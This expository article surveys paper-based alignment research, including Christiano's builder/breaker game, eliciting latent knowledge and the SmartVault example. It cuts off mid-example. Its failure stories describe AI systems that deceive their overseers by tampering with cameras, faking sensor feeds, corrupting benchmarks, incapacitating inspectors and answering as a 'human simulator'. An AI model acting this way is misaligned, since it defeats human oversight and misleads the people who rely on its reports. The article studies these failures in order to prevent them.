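# Finding errors in alignment theory without running models: counterexample search, proof and written review

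## Why some alignment researchers test ideas on paper

AI alignment research aims to build AI systems that try to do what people want. Paul Christiano, a theorist who ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI and later worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gave roughly this definition in an interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP. The definition concerns what a system is trying to do, so a clumsy assistant can be aligned and a highly capable one misaligned. Christiano thinks misalignment would matter most once machines do nearly all important intellectual work. He compares that situation to a society with ten bad employees for every human. People would have no comparable replacements for the systems, which might be able to stop them from taking the work back.

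Researchers usually test a machine learning method by training a model with it and measuring what the model does. But some alignment researchers work on schemes for AI systems that do not exist yet, and they look for mistakes on paper. One person proposes a scheme, another describes a situation where it would fail, and either may then attempt a proof or ask critics to review the argument.

### Failures that an experiment can hide

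A simple scheme shows where experiments become difficult. In *My research methodology*, Christiano (2021) imagines developers who train a model to predict what a set of cameras will show after an AI takes a given series of actions. People rate the predicted videos, and the developers train a second model to predict the ratings. When deployed, the AI searches for a plan whose predicted video would get a high rating.

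If the predictive model captures more about the world than the raters understand, then in some plans the AI gains influence in ways no rater would recognise and uses it to make the cameras show a false scene. The search picks one of these plans because a false scene can look better than anything the AI could actually bring about.

If the developers try the scheme with a weak model, nothing goes wrong, because the model cannot find such plans. With a strong enough model, the videos look excellent and the developers count the experiment as a success. The failure appears only when the system is more capable than the people overseeing it, and the experiment relies on those people to detect the failure. Christiano did not claim to know when, or whether, this would happen, but he thought it pretty likely eventually, perhaps after a long time.

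In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) worried that methods relying on AI systems being unable to outsmart people could stop working soon after systems reach human level, and that researchers might get no clear warning until the danger was close. They feared that developers would urgently need results from experiments on such failures soon after those experiments became straightforward to run.

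This leaves a good deal of room for experiments. As models become more capable, researchers can test for more of these failures. The argument depends on how long that last interval turns out to be, which nobody could measure in 2021.

Christiano also told Filan where other researchers disagree with him. Many expect that people will still be able to understand the consequences of the actions an AI proposes, even when it thinks much faster than they do, whereas he was picturing systems that reason in far more alien ways. Others think that nobody knows yet what will be hard, and that the field should prepare to collect good data as early as possible. If people can understand what such systems propose, the camera failure will rarely happen, and ordinary experiments should find most of the mistakes.

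### What a feedback loop has to deliver

Many machine learning researchers distrust theoretical work on alignment because they think it lacks good feedback loops. Christiano and colleagues report this complaint and share much of it. They think robust progress is very difficult without something that fills the role of experiment or proof.

In a feedback loop, a researcher proposes an idea, checks it, and revises it based on the result. The loop's usefulness depends on how long each cycle takes, how many flawed ideas pass the check (*misses*), and how many sound ideas fail it (*false alarms*).

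An invented example shows how these properties interact. Suppose that researchers put forward 200 proposals, of which 10 would work, and that their check misses 10% of the flawed ones and raises a false alarm on 20% of the sound ones. Of the 190 flawed proposals, 19 pass. Of the 10 sound ones, 8 pass. So 19 of the 27 survivors, about 70%, are flawed, even though the check caught nine mistakes in ten. In general, if a share *p* of the proposals is sound, *m* is the miss rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the flawed share of the survivors is

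(1 − *p*)*m* / [(1 − *p*)*m* + *p*(1 − *f*)].

When *p* is small, as it presumably is in a young field, many of the surviving ideas will be bad even if the miss rate is modest.

A short cycle can make up for some of this by allowing another check. At the same rates, that check would leave an average of 1.9 flawed proposals and 6.4 sound ones, lowering the flawed share to about 23%. But this calculation assumes that the errors in one check are independent of those in the next, which is hard to arrange when checking ideas on paper. A group that overlooks a flaw because nobody in it has had the relevant idea may well overlook it again next week.

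Testing ideas on paper is clearly faster than running experiments. Christiano and colleagues say they can work through many training strategies with pen and paper in the time an experimenter takes to build and test one. They also consider only strategies and counterexamples that they believe they could make precise, so they rarely end up in a philosophical dispute about whether a counterexample defeats a strategy. When they can't make an idea precise, they count that as a failure they can learn from. These are good reasons to think the method is quick and gives definite verdicts, but a definite verdict can still be wrong, and these reasons don't show how often the method misses errors.

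### From failure stories to builder and breaker

In *My research methodology* (March 2021), Christiano described alternating between thinking of a plausible alignment algorithm and thinking of a plausible story about how it fails. He wanted to avoid what he called egregious misalignment, in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. He also rejected any uncompetitive scheme, because developers who adopted it would fall behind those who did not.

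The camera scheme began one such chain. An obvious fix is to train AI assistants to help the raters, for instance by pointing out overlooked consequences of a plan. Proposals of this kind include iterated amplification, which splits a hard judgement into smaller pieces for assistants to handle, and debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge.

Christiano then described a failure story that applies to the whole family. An AI learns a model of the physical world through a search so large that nobody can break it into pieces and delegate them to assistants. The resulting model also predicts events off camera, such as what code a computer is running, and those predictions are economically valuable. Developers who distrust the model and refuse to use it are no longer competitive, while those who use it again face plans whose decisive steps no rater can see. The next proposal has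 to address both this story and the earlier one.

In December 2021 Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu turned the alternation into a game between a *builder*, who proposes a training strategy, and a *breaker*, who describes a case in which it fails. The two take turns, following set steps, until one of them has no answer. One person can play both roles. ARC recommended their report as the clearest way to understand its research methodology. The three researchers acknowledged as a predecessor Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2015 essay on the "methodology of foreseeable difficulties", written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They saw themselves as more interested than he was in the day-to-day process of research, and more willing to accept weird counterexamples. They did not claim that their method was necessary for aligning powerful AI.

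### Why the worst case may be easier to work on

The game applies a worst-case standard, under which any plausible counterexample defeats a proposal, however unlikely it is. This is a much higher bar than working in practice, and Christiano concedes in *My research methodology* that it may be impossible to meet. He still gives three reasons why research might be easier under this standard.

Thinking of a single story in which an algorithm fails is often easier than working out how the algorithm will behave in practice, so researchers can go through many more cycles of proposing and testing ideas. They can also spend much of their time on simple or extreme toy cases, which are easier to reason about, because a scheme that is supposed to work everywhere has to work there too. They do not need to know what future AI will look like or how quickly it will arrive, because a scheme that survives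 a search through a very wide range of possible failures has a good chance of working regardless.

Testing on paper can lead researchers to reject a scheme that would work on every neural network anyone will ever train, because the breaker only has to describe a strange but possible network on which it fails. Critics object that the networks in these counterexamples, which may simulate physics at a low level or deduce conclusions from a list of axioms, look nothing like real ones.

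Christiano agrees that real networks will not be so simple, but he thinks powerful models will probably take steps of this sort among many others. He also has not seen an alignment scheme that works *because* a model is complicated, so he doubts that a technique that fails on simple cognition will succeed on messy cognition. The method relies heavily on this judgement, which is about the schemes he knew in 2021. If someone invented a scheme that did depend on the messiness of real networks, a breaker who followed the rules would reject it.

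### How the search could end

Christiano names two results that would end the search. One is a precisely specified scheme for which nobody can tell a failure story, which he would then implement to see how it works. The other is a hard case that defeats every scheme. When he has many failure stories and can't think of a new algorithm, he tries to combine the stories into one account of why alignment might be impossible. He regards this as a kind of victory too, since it could show what the fundamental difficulty is and which facts about the world any working scheme would have to rely on.

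He put the chance of finding a scheme with no known failure story at 25–50%. He admitted that this estimate rested on "a soup of optimistic intuitions". One was that problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science surprisingly often end in either a solution or a clear picture of why there is none. The problem had also come to seem much less hopeless to him over the previous ten years, and he noted that modern machine learning consists largely of simple algorithms that look good on paper and scale well.

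But he acknowledged that the problem is far less precise than theorists normally tolerate, and he thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and that only empirical work would matter. He told Filan that some colleagues expected him to spend years making no progress with the method and then give up.

The 25–50% figure is the chance of arriving at a scheme in which people cannot find a flaw, though such a scheme may still have one. Christiano expected convincing arguments backed by some years of failed attempts to break the scheme, rather than a proof of safety, and experiments could still turn up failures that nobody had anticipated. He thought the practical work would eventually be orders of magnitude larger than the theory, and he wanted people to pursue both in parallel. The hard case is also inconclusive, because a situation may defeat every known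 scheme only because the builders lack an idea.

### Older relatives of the method

Theorists who design algorithms also look for the worst case. They may start with a vague one, such as a graph (a network of points and links) made of two dense clusters with only two links between them. They explain how the algorithm would fail on it, then try to fix the algorithm. If anyone doubts the explanation, they can write down every point and link. An alignment researcher's story about how an AI would fail always leaves something unspecified, because nobody can write down a whole world. Christiano grants that algorithm designers therefore have a better-grounded sense of what counts as a hard case, though he adds that they very rarely need to write out the full graph.

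Early cryptography is a closer match. In *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography*, Rogaway (2004) gives a history that he admits is simplified. In his account, the field was all about schemes and attacks until 1982, and people could gain confidence in a scheme only by watching clever colleagues fail to break it. That year, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali defined what it means for an encrypted message to stay private. Such a definition has to state what an attacker may do and when the attack has succeeded. Goldwasser and Micali could then prove that their scheme met the definition, provided that a certain computational problem is hard.

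Bellare writes in *Practice-Oriented Provable-Security* (1999) that setting out the attacker model and the definition is probably the central step, although it involves no proof. Christiano places his own work before that step. Cryptographers used to tell informal stories about how someone might learn something about a secret, and they gradually replaced these with exact definitions. He believes that alignment researchers are also searching for a precise problem. Until they find it, their confidence in a scheme rests on informal stories like those cryptographers relied on before 1982.

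The philosopher of mathematics Imre Lakatos described a similar back-and-forth in *Proofs and Refutations* (1976), a dialogue among students who discuss proofs of Euler's formula. Under the formula, the number of corners of a polyhedron (a solid with flat faces) minus its edges plus its faces is always 2. A cube obeys the formula (8 − 12 + 6 = 2), but a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it does not (16 − 24 + 12 = 4). The students can give up the formula as it stands or reconsider what they meant by a polyhedron.

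A builder who faces a counterexample can similarly either change the proposal or add an assumption about the world that rules out the case. Christiano sometimes adds an assumption after working through the failure story in detail and finding that it conflicts with something he believes about the world. He thinks it is valuable at that point to say exactly what the assumption is and why it justifies setting the failure aside.

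## How to set up and judge one round

The builder and the breaker need to agree on what counts as winning a round. Christiano and colleagues wrote their rules for the problem of eliciting *latent knowledge*, which is what a model represents internally about the world but does not include in its outputs. In their setup, a *predictor* forecasts what cameras and other sensors will show, and developers train a *reporter* to answer questions using the predictor's internal state. The rules apply to other problems with small changes.

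### The five steps

The examples in brackets come from the simplest proposal that they considered.

1. The builder proposes a training strategy. (Train the reporter on questions that people can answer with confidence, and hope that it also answers harder ones honestly.)
2. The breaker describes a test case, a simplified world in which the strategy might fail. (The predictor and the people who label the training data describe the world in different terms.)
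3. The builder describes the reporter that training ought to produce in that world. (A *direct translator*, which answers according to what the predictor represents as true.)
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead. (A *human simulator*, which answers what a person would believe after seeing the same sensor data.)
5. The builder tries to show that the breaker's scenario is implausible.

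To do this, the builder can ask for more details and look for a contradiction among them, or argue that training would produce the good reporter after all. If the builder succeeds, the breaker has to find a new test case; otherwise, the builder has to find a new proposal. In practice, the builder often gets a chance to revise the description of the good reporter first, perhaps by borrowing an idea from the bad one. The players look for a new proposal or test case only when neither can improve their reporter.

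The breaker can leave nearly everything about a test case's world unspecified, and mainly has to say how the predictor works internally and how people answer the questions in the training data. Christiano and colleagues usually assumed that both reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which the probability of each depends on a few others. The builder can't dismiss such a predictor as unlikely, because it is logically consistent and physically possible, but can object that the simplification leaves out something the proposal relies on, such as a particular way people learn. The breaker must then produce a test case that includes it.

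Players need a description of what a good reporter would do in the test case, because without one they can't tell whether the bad reporter failed. Christiano and colleagues had no general definition of a correct translation from the predictor's terms into human ones, so they chose test cases where the correct translation was obvious and left the less clear ones for later.

The breaker only has to show that training could produce the bad reporter, not that it would. Two reporters that give the same answers on every training example get the same score, and the builder loses if nobody can say which one training would find. The breaker's suggestion must still be somewhat plausible. Christiano and colleagues set aside a reporter that answers correctly except when the year is 2022, when it says "banana", because they thought that realistic regularization (techniques that steer training away from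 needlessly complicated models) would deal with it.

### What the breaker has to show

In this problem, the breaker has to argue that the model understood the question, that its answer was unambiguously wrong, and that it knew better. A model clearly understands a question if it can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about what the words mean. Its answer is unambiguously wrong if the question is about something concrete that people can easily grasp, and the situation is a central example rather than a borderline one.

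Suppose someone asks, "Is this the same chair I was sitting on a minute ago?" A model that represents the world as constantly changing physical fields may have no concept of a lasting chair, but its answer should still be yes if nothing has happened to the chair. If someone has secretly swapped in a lookalike, and the model's answer is that the chair looks the same because nothing happened to it, that answer is clearly wrong and the breaker can use it. Now suppose people believe flu comes from miasma, or bad air, while the model represents it as caused by viruses. The breaker can't win with a question about miasma, because the human concept is too vague for the question to have a clear answer.

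Showing that the model knew better is the hardest part, since nobody has a definition of knowledge that settles the matter. The most convincing case is a model that correctly predicts the visible consequences of an event while denying that the event took place. Christiano and colleagues also give some informal criteria for the breaker to meet together:

- The question is about something real, whose effects people roughly understand.
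- The right and wrong answers are very different.
- The model answers such questions correctly wherever people can work out the truth (if doing so helped it in training).
- Some feature of the model's computation tracks the fact in question, and the model predicts better *because* it does.

A case that meets all of these is strong evidence against a proposal, but the builder may still argue that the model didn't really know. In the end, people have to judge whether it did. Christiano and colleagues found this unsatisfying, but they did not think it mattered yet because every approach they had examined failed in a way nobody would dispute. It may matter more as proposals improve, since the remaining counterexamples will presumably be less clear-cut.

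### When a scheme costs too much

A breaker can also win by showing that an honest scheme would need too much computation. Christiano and colleagues compare every proposal with an "unaligned benchmark", the model developers would train if they ignored the alignment problem. The modified model must take a similar amount of computation to train, run in similar time, and do the original job about as well. Ideally, the extra computation would also grow more slowly than the computation the benchmark needs.

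The outcome of some rounds depends on this requirement. In one proposal, AI assistants help people do science so that they can understand what the predictor understands. The breaker replies that training a network to predict how proteins fold may take far fewer resources than training one that can also explain why they fold that way. People might then lack the resources to learn everything the predictor knows, and a bad reporter could give false answers about whatever they had not learned. The builder is allowed to argue that groups of people doing science could learn anything that training finds. But the breaker can answer "no" each time the builder asks whether people could discover some fact by some method, and Christiano and colleagues did not see how a builder would catch such a breaker in a contradiction.

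Cost is probably the weakest basis for judging a proposal on paper. In *My research methodology*, Christiano expects that researchers will need experiments to find out whether a scheme costs 1.01 times as much as the benchmark or 101 times as much. It helps to record why each proposal lost, because one that lost only on cost may deserve another look once someone can measure that cost.

### How much detail to give

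Most rounds start with a loose idea, such as labelling only the examples people feel sure about, which could lead to many training strategies. The breaker first tries to defeat all of them at once. If that fails, the builder fills in details, which gives the breaker an easier, more specific target. A general counterexample can save a lot of work. In *ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center used the same counterexample, in which training finds an obfuscated version of the bad reporter, against more than one proposed strategy.

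Players rarely need to work out a proposal or a counterexample in full. Christiano and colleagues compare a vague step to a mathematician's informal proof, which is acceptable if someone could formalize it when asked. A breaker who tries to make a counterexample precise and can't has probably taken an intuition too far.

A sceptic might ask how the AI in the story about hacked cameras fools people. Christiano suggests that it changes configuration files, which opens a security hole nobody understands, and sends an innocent-looking email that recruits an outside attacker. The sceptic might then ask why corrupting the data would earn a higher rating. Perhaps the developers wanted the AI to design a computing cluster, and it corrupts the benchmarks they use to estimate the cluster's performance. Each answer gives the builder something new to check.

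A story can also be so general that it defeats every proposal. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, offered one in the comments on *My research methodology*. In his story, developers overlook some situation when training a model. The model learns a rule of thumb that works in every situation they considered but fails in the one they missed, which then occurs. Shah asked why this was not a valid counterexample to every proposal.

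Christiano replied that he basically starts there, but then has to explain why the rule and the circumstance lead the model to kill people. He keeps adding details. Sometimes they contradict each other and he backtracks, and sometimes he becomes convinced that the rest can be filled in consistently. He has to stop at some point, because nobody can specify a model's billion parameters one at a time. Shah did not object, but he did not think he could reproduce Christiano's intuitions about when to stop. If an experienced researcher finds that hard, two competent people may well judge the same round differently.

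### Checking a counterexample for contradictions

Christiano scrutinized his own case against *imitative generalization* in this way. That proposal was meant to solve the problem of off-camera events, which had defeated iterated amplification. Developers search through models that a person can understand, perhaps with help from AI assistants, rather than models that nobody can follow. They look for one that the person finds plausible and can use to predict the data, such as the next pixel of a video. The hope is that someone who understands the model could also tell whether the camera was being hacked.

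In Christiano's failure story, the search finds a description of the world in terms of atoms. A simulation of the atoms predicts everything else, including human behaviour, and there is an easy way to read the video data off the simulated computers. But people also need a bridge, meaning facts about which arrangements of atoms count as a person or a camera. Write *D* for the description of the atoms and *B* for the bridge. If the search scores a model by its prior probability multiplied by how well it predicts the data, the score with the bridge included is

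P(*D*) × P(*B* | *D*) × P(data | *D*).

*B* does not appear in the last factor because the atoms already predict the data without it. Unless the bridge is certain given the atoms, P(*B* | *D*) is less than 1, so including the bridge lowers the score and the search leaves out the facts that people needed.

Christiano found that this story was inconsistent. The computer running the simulation is part of the world it has to simulate, and no computer can run a detailed physical simulation that includes itself. At this point the builder had a good answer.

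Christiano then repaired the story so that the AI has to reason about some parts of the world with rough, high-level shortcuts. Its concepts may still be more fine-grained than human ones, or simply alien, and the difficulty comes back. The calculation above depended on a model that predicts the data without the bridge, and atoms were one example of such a model. A contradiction defeats a counterexample only if the failure depends on the contradictory part. After more thought, Christiano decided that the repaired story could probably happen, and he went back to improving or replacing imitative generalization.

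One commenter still couldn't see how the story led to disaster, because they expected people to notice that they could not predict anything they cared about and send the AI back to search again. A breaker could reply that finding any model with the bridge might take so many resources that developers who insisted on one would fall behind. But this reply adds a claim about resources that Christiano's short version of the story did not argue for.

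### How strict to be about plausibility

Christiano included that case partly to show how broadly he is willing to use the word "plausible". Another commenter proposed five levels of strictness for what would satisfy the researcher.

| Level | The researcher is satisfied when |
|---|---|
| Naive | someone can tell a story about how the scheme works |
| Typical case | after a hard search for failures, failure does not seem the most likely outcome |
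| Worst case | after a hard search, nobody can think of a plausible failure |
| Ordinary paranoia | after a hard search, nobody can think of a failure that is logically and physically possible |
| Security mindset | the search has found nothing, and someone can also write out an argument that the scheme won't fail, from concrete premises that are each very likely to be true |

The commenter expected many AI labs to settle for the naive level and the better ones to reach the typical case. Christiano's method seemed to belong at the worst-case level, but the commenter pointed out that this depends on how strictly "plausible" is defined. Under a strict definition, the method is close to the typical case, and under a loose one, it becomes ordinary paranoia.

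Christiano did not think the worst-case level and ordinary paranoia were very different. He saw no need for a firm line between them, since the most plausible remaining failure should become less plausible as the work goes on. He regarded a written argument for safety as a more distant stopping point for the same method, and he expected experiments to replace more of the theory as researchers approached that point. Because the line can move, a claim that nobody has found a counterexample means little unless the researchers also say how implausible a failure they were willing to consider.

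### When to give up on a proposal

A commenter on the same post compared the method to counterexample-guided techniques from programming languages research. The aim is to find a proposal *x* that is safe in every plausible world. One starts with any *x* and an empty list of counterexamples. Whenever someone finds a plausible world in which *x* fails, they add it to the list, and the next *x* must be safe in every world listed so far.

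A builder can easily forget the older entries. Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar complaint about iterated amplification in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*. He thought Christiano's answer to each of his objections dealt with part of it but made other difficulties worse, and he could not see any single concrete version of the scheme in which all the answers held at once.

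On paper, the loop ends when the breaker runs out of ideas, which is much weaker evidence than the formal technique provides by continuing until no further counterexample exists. *An exercise to build intuitions on AGI risk* has a different stopping rule for beginners who play both roles: they finish the breaker phase when they have become much more pessimistic about the exact proposal they wrote down, even if they still like the general idea. This rule suits a training exercise, but a beginner with a sound proposal might never meet it. The exercise also includes advice to show the proposal to other people, since anyone can design a security system that they can't break themselves.

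Shah asked Christiano how he could tell when a failure story was compelling enough to go back to looking for algorithms, with iterated amplification in mind. As Shah remembered it, people had pointed out around 2016 that some tasks seemed very hard to split into pieces for assistants, such as translating between two languages when each assistant knows only one, or reproducing a brilliant flash of insight. *Inaccessible Information* (Christiano, 2020) seemed to Shah to make mostly the same objection more clearly and generally, so he wanted to know what had changed.

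Christiano answered that his bar for plausibility is low, and that a story is "basically plausible until proven implausible". By that standard, he could nearly always tell a story about how amplification might fail. He also saw no clear distinction between making big changes to an algorithm and replacing it.

He stayed optimistic because he had a reply to the translation objection. When he discussed it at a workshop, in 2016 as he recalls, he thought the learning itself might take place inside the large tree of assistants, and the open problem seemed to be how to keep that learning aligned. Until mid-2017 he thought it plausible that something like amplification would work without too many big changes. By early 2018 he believed it needed more fundamental ingredients. The main problem was that learning from a large dataset produces intermediate results, such as summary statistics for each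 half of the data, that are too large for the model to memorize and too complex for it to recompute each time someone uses it.

Christiano gave several reasons for the delay. He had moved into applied work in 2016, and his views on the theory then changed more slowly. He did not yet have a clear idea of what a system would need to do to be safe, and had to work through many examples to get one. There were also too many possibly broken parts to give each the attention it deserved, including one that he thought should have been obvious in advance. Publication took longer. The 2020 post covered the same kinds of hard cases as one he had written about a year and a half earlier, and he described it as clarifying his views rather than changing them. If these recollections are right, he changed his mind about two years after the objection, and the post that Shah found clear came about four years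 after it.

The delay happened despite a low bar for plausibility, because the builder had a reply and nobody made it precise soon enough. The reply, that learning could happen inside the tree, was in effect a new proposal. If someone had written it out as one in 2016, a breaker could have immediately asked where the intermediate results would go.

### Arguing for a probable conclusion

Another alignment researcher, Abram Demski, adapted the game in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*. He treats it as cooperative because both players want a plan that will avoid catastrophe, with the breaker mainly responsible for avoiding misses and the builder for avoiding false alarms. A helpful breaker looks for counterexamples that rule out as many similar proposals as possible. Demski takes a fiddly technical objection as a good sign, since a breaker who thought the whole plan was doomed should have given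 a more basic counterexample if one was available.

The builder tries to write what Demski calls a robust argument. Such an argument has clearly stated assumptions, as few and as plausible as possible, sound reasoning at every step, and a conclusion that meaningfully guarantees safety. Demski also suggests counting how many assumptions could fail with at least one argument still standing. Suppose a builder has three assumptions and three arguments for safety, each using a different pair of the assumptions. If any one assumption fails, one argument still stands, so the safety margin is 1. Demski warns that people can inflate this number by accepting weak arguments, and he would be delighted to have even one convincing argument, which would give a margin of zero.

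The breaker can attack an assumption by describing a plausible case in which it is false. The breaker can also show a gap in the reasoning by describing a case that fits all the assumptions and still ends badly. The builder then has to argue in more detail or add another explicit assumption.

In both kinds of attack, the breaker claims that a failure is possible, not that it will happen. Demski finds it understandable that someone reading the alignment literature might mistakenly conclude that researchers are confident that AI systems trained with rewards will *wirehead*, or seize control of their own reward signal. The breaker claims only that the reward signal can't rule this out, because an agent that cares only about the signal may behave just as well in training as one that learned the intended lesson. If a builder proposed a plan that relied on agents wireheading, the breaker would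 ask what happens if they don't.

Demski does not always require a plan to meet the worst-case standard. The builder may argue that a plan will *probably* work, as long as they state the probabilities the argument relies on. Suppose a plan needs at least one of several coins to land heads, and the breaker points out that they could all land tails. With ten fair coins the chance of that is 1 in 1,024, which may be far too high if failure would be catastrophic. With a billion coins it is negligible. But one unlikely counterexample may suggest others. If there are twenty separate ways to fail, each with a probability of 0.1%, the total risk could be as high as 2%.

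This version also allows experiments. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, objected that the method leads people to abandon promising approaches over speculative dangers that they could investigate. Demski replied that when a breaker uncovers a testable assumption, the builder can test it next. He admitted to a bias against such tests because he did not see how to generalize with high confidence from today's systems to highly capable future ones.

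## A worked case: training a model to report what it knows

Christiano and colleagues set most of their rounds in an imaginary building called the SmartVault. It holds a diamond and a vast array of sensors and actuators, which can stop very sophisticated thieves if operated in the right combination. The owners don't know how to operate them, so they have an AI do it. The owners see the diamond only on camera, and many of the AI's action sequences are too complicated for them to follow.

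The AI works like the camera scheme from *My research methodology*. The predictor uses what the camera has shown so far to forecast the video that would follow each possible sequence of actions, and the AI carries out the sequence whose video people would rate highest. It fails in the same way, because a plan that swaps the diamond for a fake, or feeds the camera a false picture, gets as good a rating as one that stops the thief.

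The owners could install more cameras and point them at each other. Christiano and colleagues thought this was sensible but didn't want to rely on it, because a clever enough plan might get past any set of sensors. They also disliked having to add more and more sensors to protect the diamond from the AI guarding it. Sending someone to look isn't a reliable check either, because in the worst case the AI incapacitates the inspectors and writes their report for them.

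The predictor has to account for camera tampering somehow to forecast correctly that the camera will keep showing a diamond afterward. So the developers attach a reporter to the predictor's internal computation and ask the reporter, "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the answer is no, they can reject the plan without finding out how the theft would have worked.

### Two ways to answer the same question

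In the test case, the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets. Each node is a variable that stands for some feature of the world, and arrows show which other nodes its probability depends on. Someone who observes a few nodes can then work out the probabilities of the other nodes' values.

Here is a tiny invented net for the people. They believe that a thief gets the diamond in 10% of attempts, and that a successful thief manages to fake the camera picture 1% of the time. If the diamond is safe, the camera shows it. When they see a diamond on camera, the probability that it is really there is

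0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.01) ≈ 99.9%.

The predictor's net has many more nodes, perhaps including one for the voltage on a particular wire. Suppose another represents how certain actions affect the camera's memory. Given a plan that corrupts this memory, the predictor may be almost 100% confident that the diamond is gone while predicting exactly the same picture. The people calculate correctly, but their net has no node for the effect on the camera's memory.

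The direct translator works out the value of each human node from the predictor's nodes. The people might have a node for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack", while the predictor has a node for what is at each point in space. The direct translator finds the points that contain the diamond and answers with the human description that fits them. The human simulator copies over only the actions and the video, including the predicted part. It then fills in the remaining human nodes with the same calculation as above and answers that the diamond is safe.

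Christiano and colleagues did not expect a real predictor to be a tidy Bayes net, but they had tried several other simple test cases and found that similar counterexamples applied to all of them.

### Why the training data may not help

The figures in this example are also invented. Developers collect 1,000 training videos in which a weak AI tampers with the camera so clumsily that anyone can see it, and people label every video correctly. The direct translator and the human simulator both match all 1,000 labels. After deployment, the SmartVault AI tampers invisibly in 500 cases. The predictor's net registers the tampering each time, so the direct translator gets all 500 cases right and the human simulator gets them all wrong.

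Now suppose 10 of the training labels are wrong in a predictable way, because people always mistake a certain reflection for the diamond. The human simulator reproduces these mistakes, so it still matches every label, while the direct translator gives the true answers and fails to match those 10 labels.

| | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatches with 1,000 correct labels | 0 | 0 |
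| Mismatches when 10 labels contain predictable mistakes | 10 | 0 |
| Wrong answers in 500 cases of invisible tampering | 0 | 500 |

Correct labels don't favour either reporter, but the 10 mistakes make training favour the human simulator. Random mistakes would do less damage, because the human simulator couldn't predict them either. Holding back some of the 1,000 videos as a test wouldn't reveal the problem, since the human simulator would pass that test too.

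Eliezer Yudkowsky had already described much the same problem, and seemed more worried about the mistaken labels than about what happens when the labels are perfect. Christiano and colleagues put the mistakes aside because they saw several ways to reduce them. Developers could count an answer as wrong only when some other answer is clearly better. They could also train an AI critic to point out how a labeller might have been misled, or find and recheck the few labels with an unusually large influence on the reporter. A method that preferred the direct translator on perfect data would also tolerate some mistakes. Nobody had such a method, so Christiano and colleagues assumed perfect labels and looked for one.

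### Getting better labels

The simplest proposal was to label only easy cases. Christiano and colleagues found this plausible at first sight, because the predictor has already worked out what is going on and translating its conclusions may be the most natural way to answer. But they had no argument that training would find the direct translator, so under the rules the builder had to try something else.

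The builder next suggests using labels from a human operator. A trusted person runs the SmartVault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels the video. Suppose the camera has a hundred software vulnerabilities that a person could find. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and exploits number 9. An observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that nobody tampered with the camera. A reporter that imitates the observer now gives an answer that contradicts the label, while the direct translator's answer matches it.

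The breaker answers with a reporter that uses the human net far more thoroughly than any observer could. It checks for all hundred vulnerabilities, so it catches the operator. It fails only when the predictor has also missed the operator's trick, and then the direct translator fails too, so the two do equally well in training. The SmartVault AI, however, might exploit a fact about transistors that lets harmless-looking actions corrupt the camera's memory. If the human net contains nothing about that fact, even a perfect search through it won't reveal the tampering.

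The obvious fix is to extend the human net with **AI-assisted science**. AI assistants run experiments, suggest hypotheses and explain what they find, and the operator uses what they learn to devise and label better tricks. Christiano and colleagues did not know how to train such assistants safely, but assumed for the sake of argument that methods like debate and iterated amplification would work.

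Even so, the breaker can raise the same objection about computation as in the protein-folding example. The predictor learns by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network slightly so that its outputs fit the data better. Gradient descent may learn some facts with much less computation than science does. A bad reporter can then match every label by reasoning with the best human-understandable net the budget allows.

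With **imitative generalization**, developers would use gradient descent to improve people's own understanding. They would search directly for the change to the human net that lets people, with AI help, make the best predictions. The search would use about as much computation as training the original AI would have. An operator would then use the improved net to run the SmartVault and label the videos.

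The problem in Christiano's earlier story about atoms also arises here. The builder hopes the search will add something about transistors and leave the "diamond" and "robber" nodes alone. But the net that predicts best may lack those nodes, or they may remain but mean something different, which could be worse because people might not notice. The operator could then predict the video very well without knowing how to label anything it doesn't show.

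Christiano and colleagues call this an **ontology mismatch**. An ontology is the set of concepts someone uses to describe the world. The mismatch leaves the builder roughly where they started, with a net that predicts very well but no reliable way to find out what it implies about the diamond.

The builder has gained something, because people can now look inside the net. Christiano and colleagues imagine aliens who are simulating our universe handing us the code, a computer that can run it, and the program that turns it into video. Discovering the rules of the simulation ourselves might have taken tens of thousands of years, but finding ourselves in the code might take only a few, because the right match could be obvious once someone thought of it. This didn't satisfy them, because they wanted to describe how people would recognise the right match in any net that a breaker might give them.

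They also did not think a mismatch between everyday objects and atoms was very likely. They worried most about a messy mismatch, in which the model's concepts aren't simply more or less detailed than human ones and may not even look like concepts. They pointed to large language models, where researchers could recognise some of the internal structures but not many others. They were unsure whether this kind of mismatch accounted for 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty.

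In each of these rounds, the breaker's reporter imitates the people who wrote the labels, however well informed they have become. The same strategy works against almost any proposal that only improves the data. Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* (ELK is short for eliciting latent knowledge) generalized this strategy, advising breakers to look for cases where "you get what you train for". It added that better data alone probably couldn't solve the problem, and that training would have to take account of how the reporter works as well as what it answers.

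### Penalizing the human simulator

One way to do that is to add a *regularizer*, an extra penalty that depends on some feature of the reporter, such as its size. Training then minimizes

mismatches with the labels + λ × penalty,

where λ is a number that sets how much the penalty counts. If the labels are perfect, the reporter with the lower penalty wins. If 10 of them are predictably wrong, as in the invented example, the direct translator's penalty has to be lower by more than 10/λ. The builder needs a penalty that is always higher for the human simulator, and the breaker looks for a predictor that makes it lower.

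A penalty on complexity ought to favour the direct translator over the human simulator. The simulator has to contain everything people believe about the world and a way of reasoning from it, while the translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms. The builder can widen this gap in complexity by training a separate reporter for a single question, such as where the diamond is.

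The trouble is that the human simulator's size depends on the human net, while the direct translator may have to grow with the predictor. Christiano and colleagues worked through an unusually precise example in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die at each step depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. The predictor tracks every cell. The people in this world see only the total number of live cells in each 1,000 by 1,000 block, and they think in terms of objects, such as a five-cell pattern that moves diagonally.

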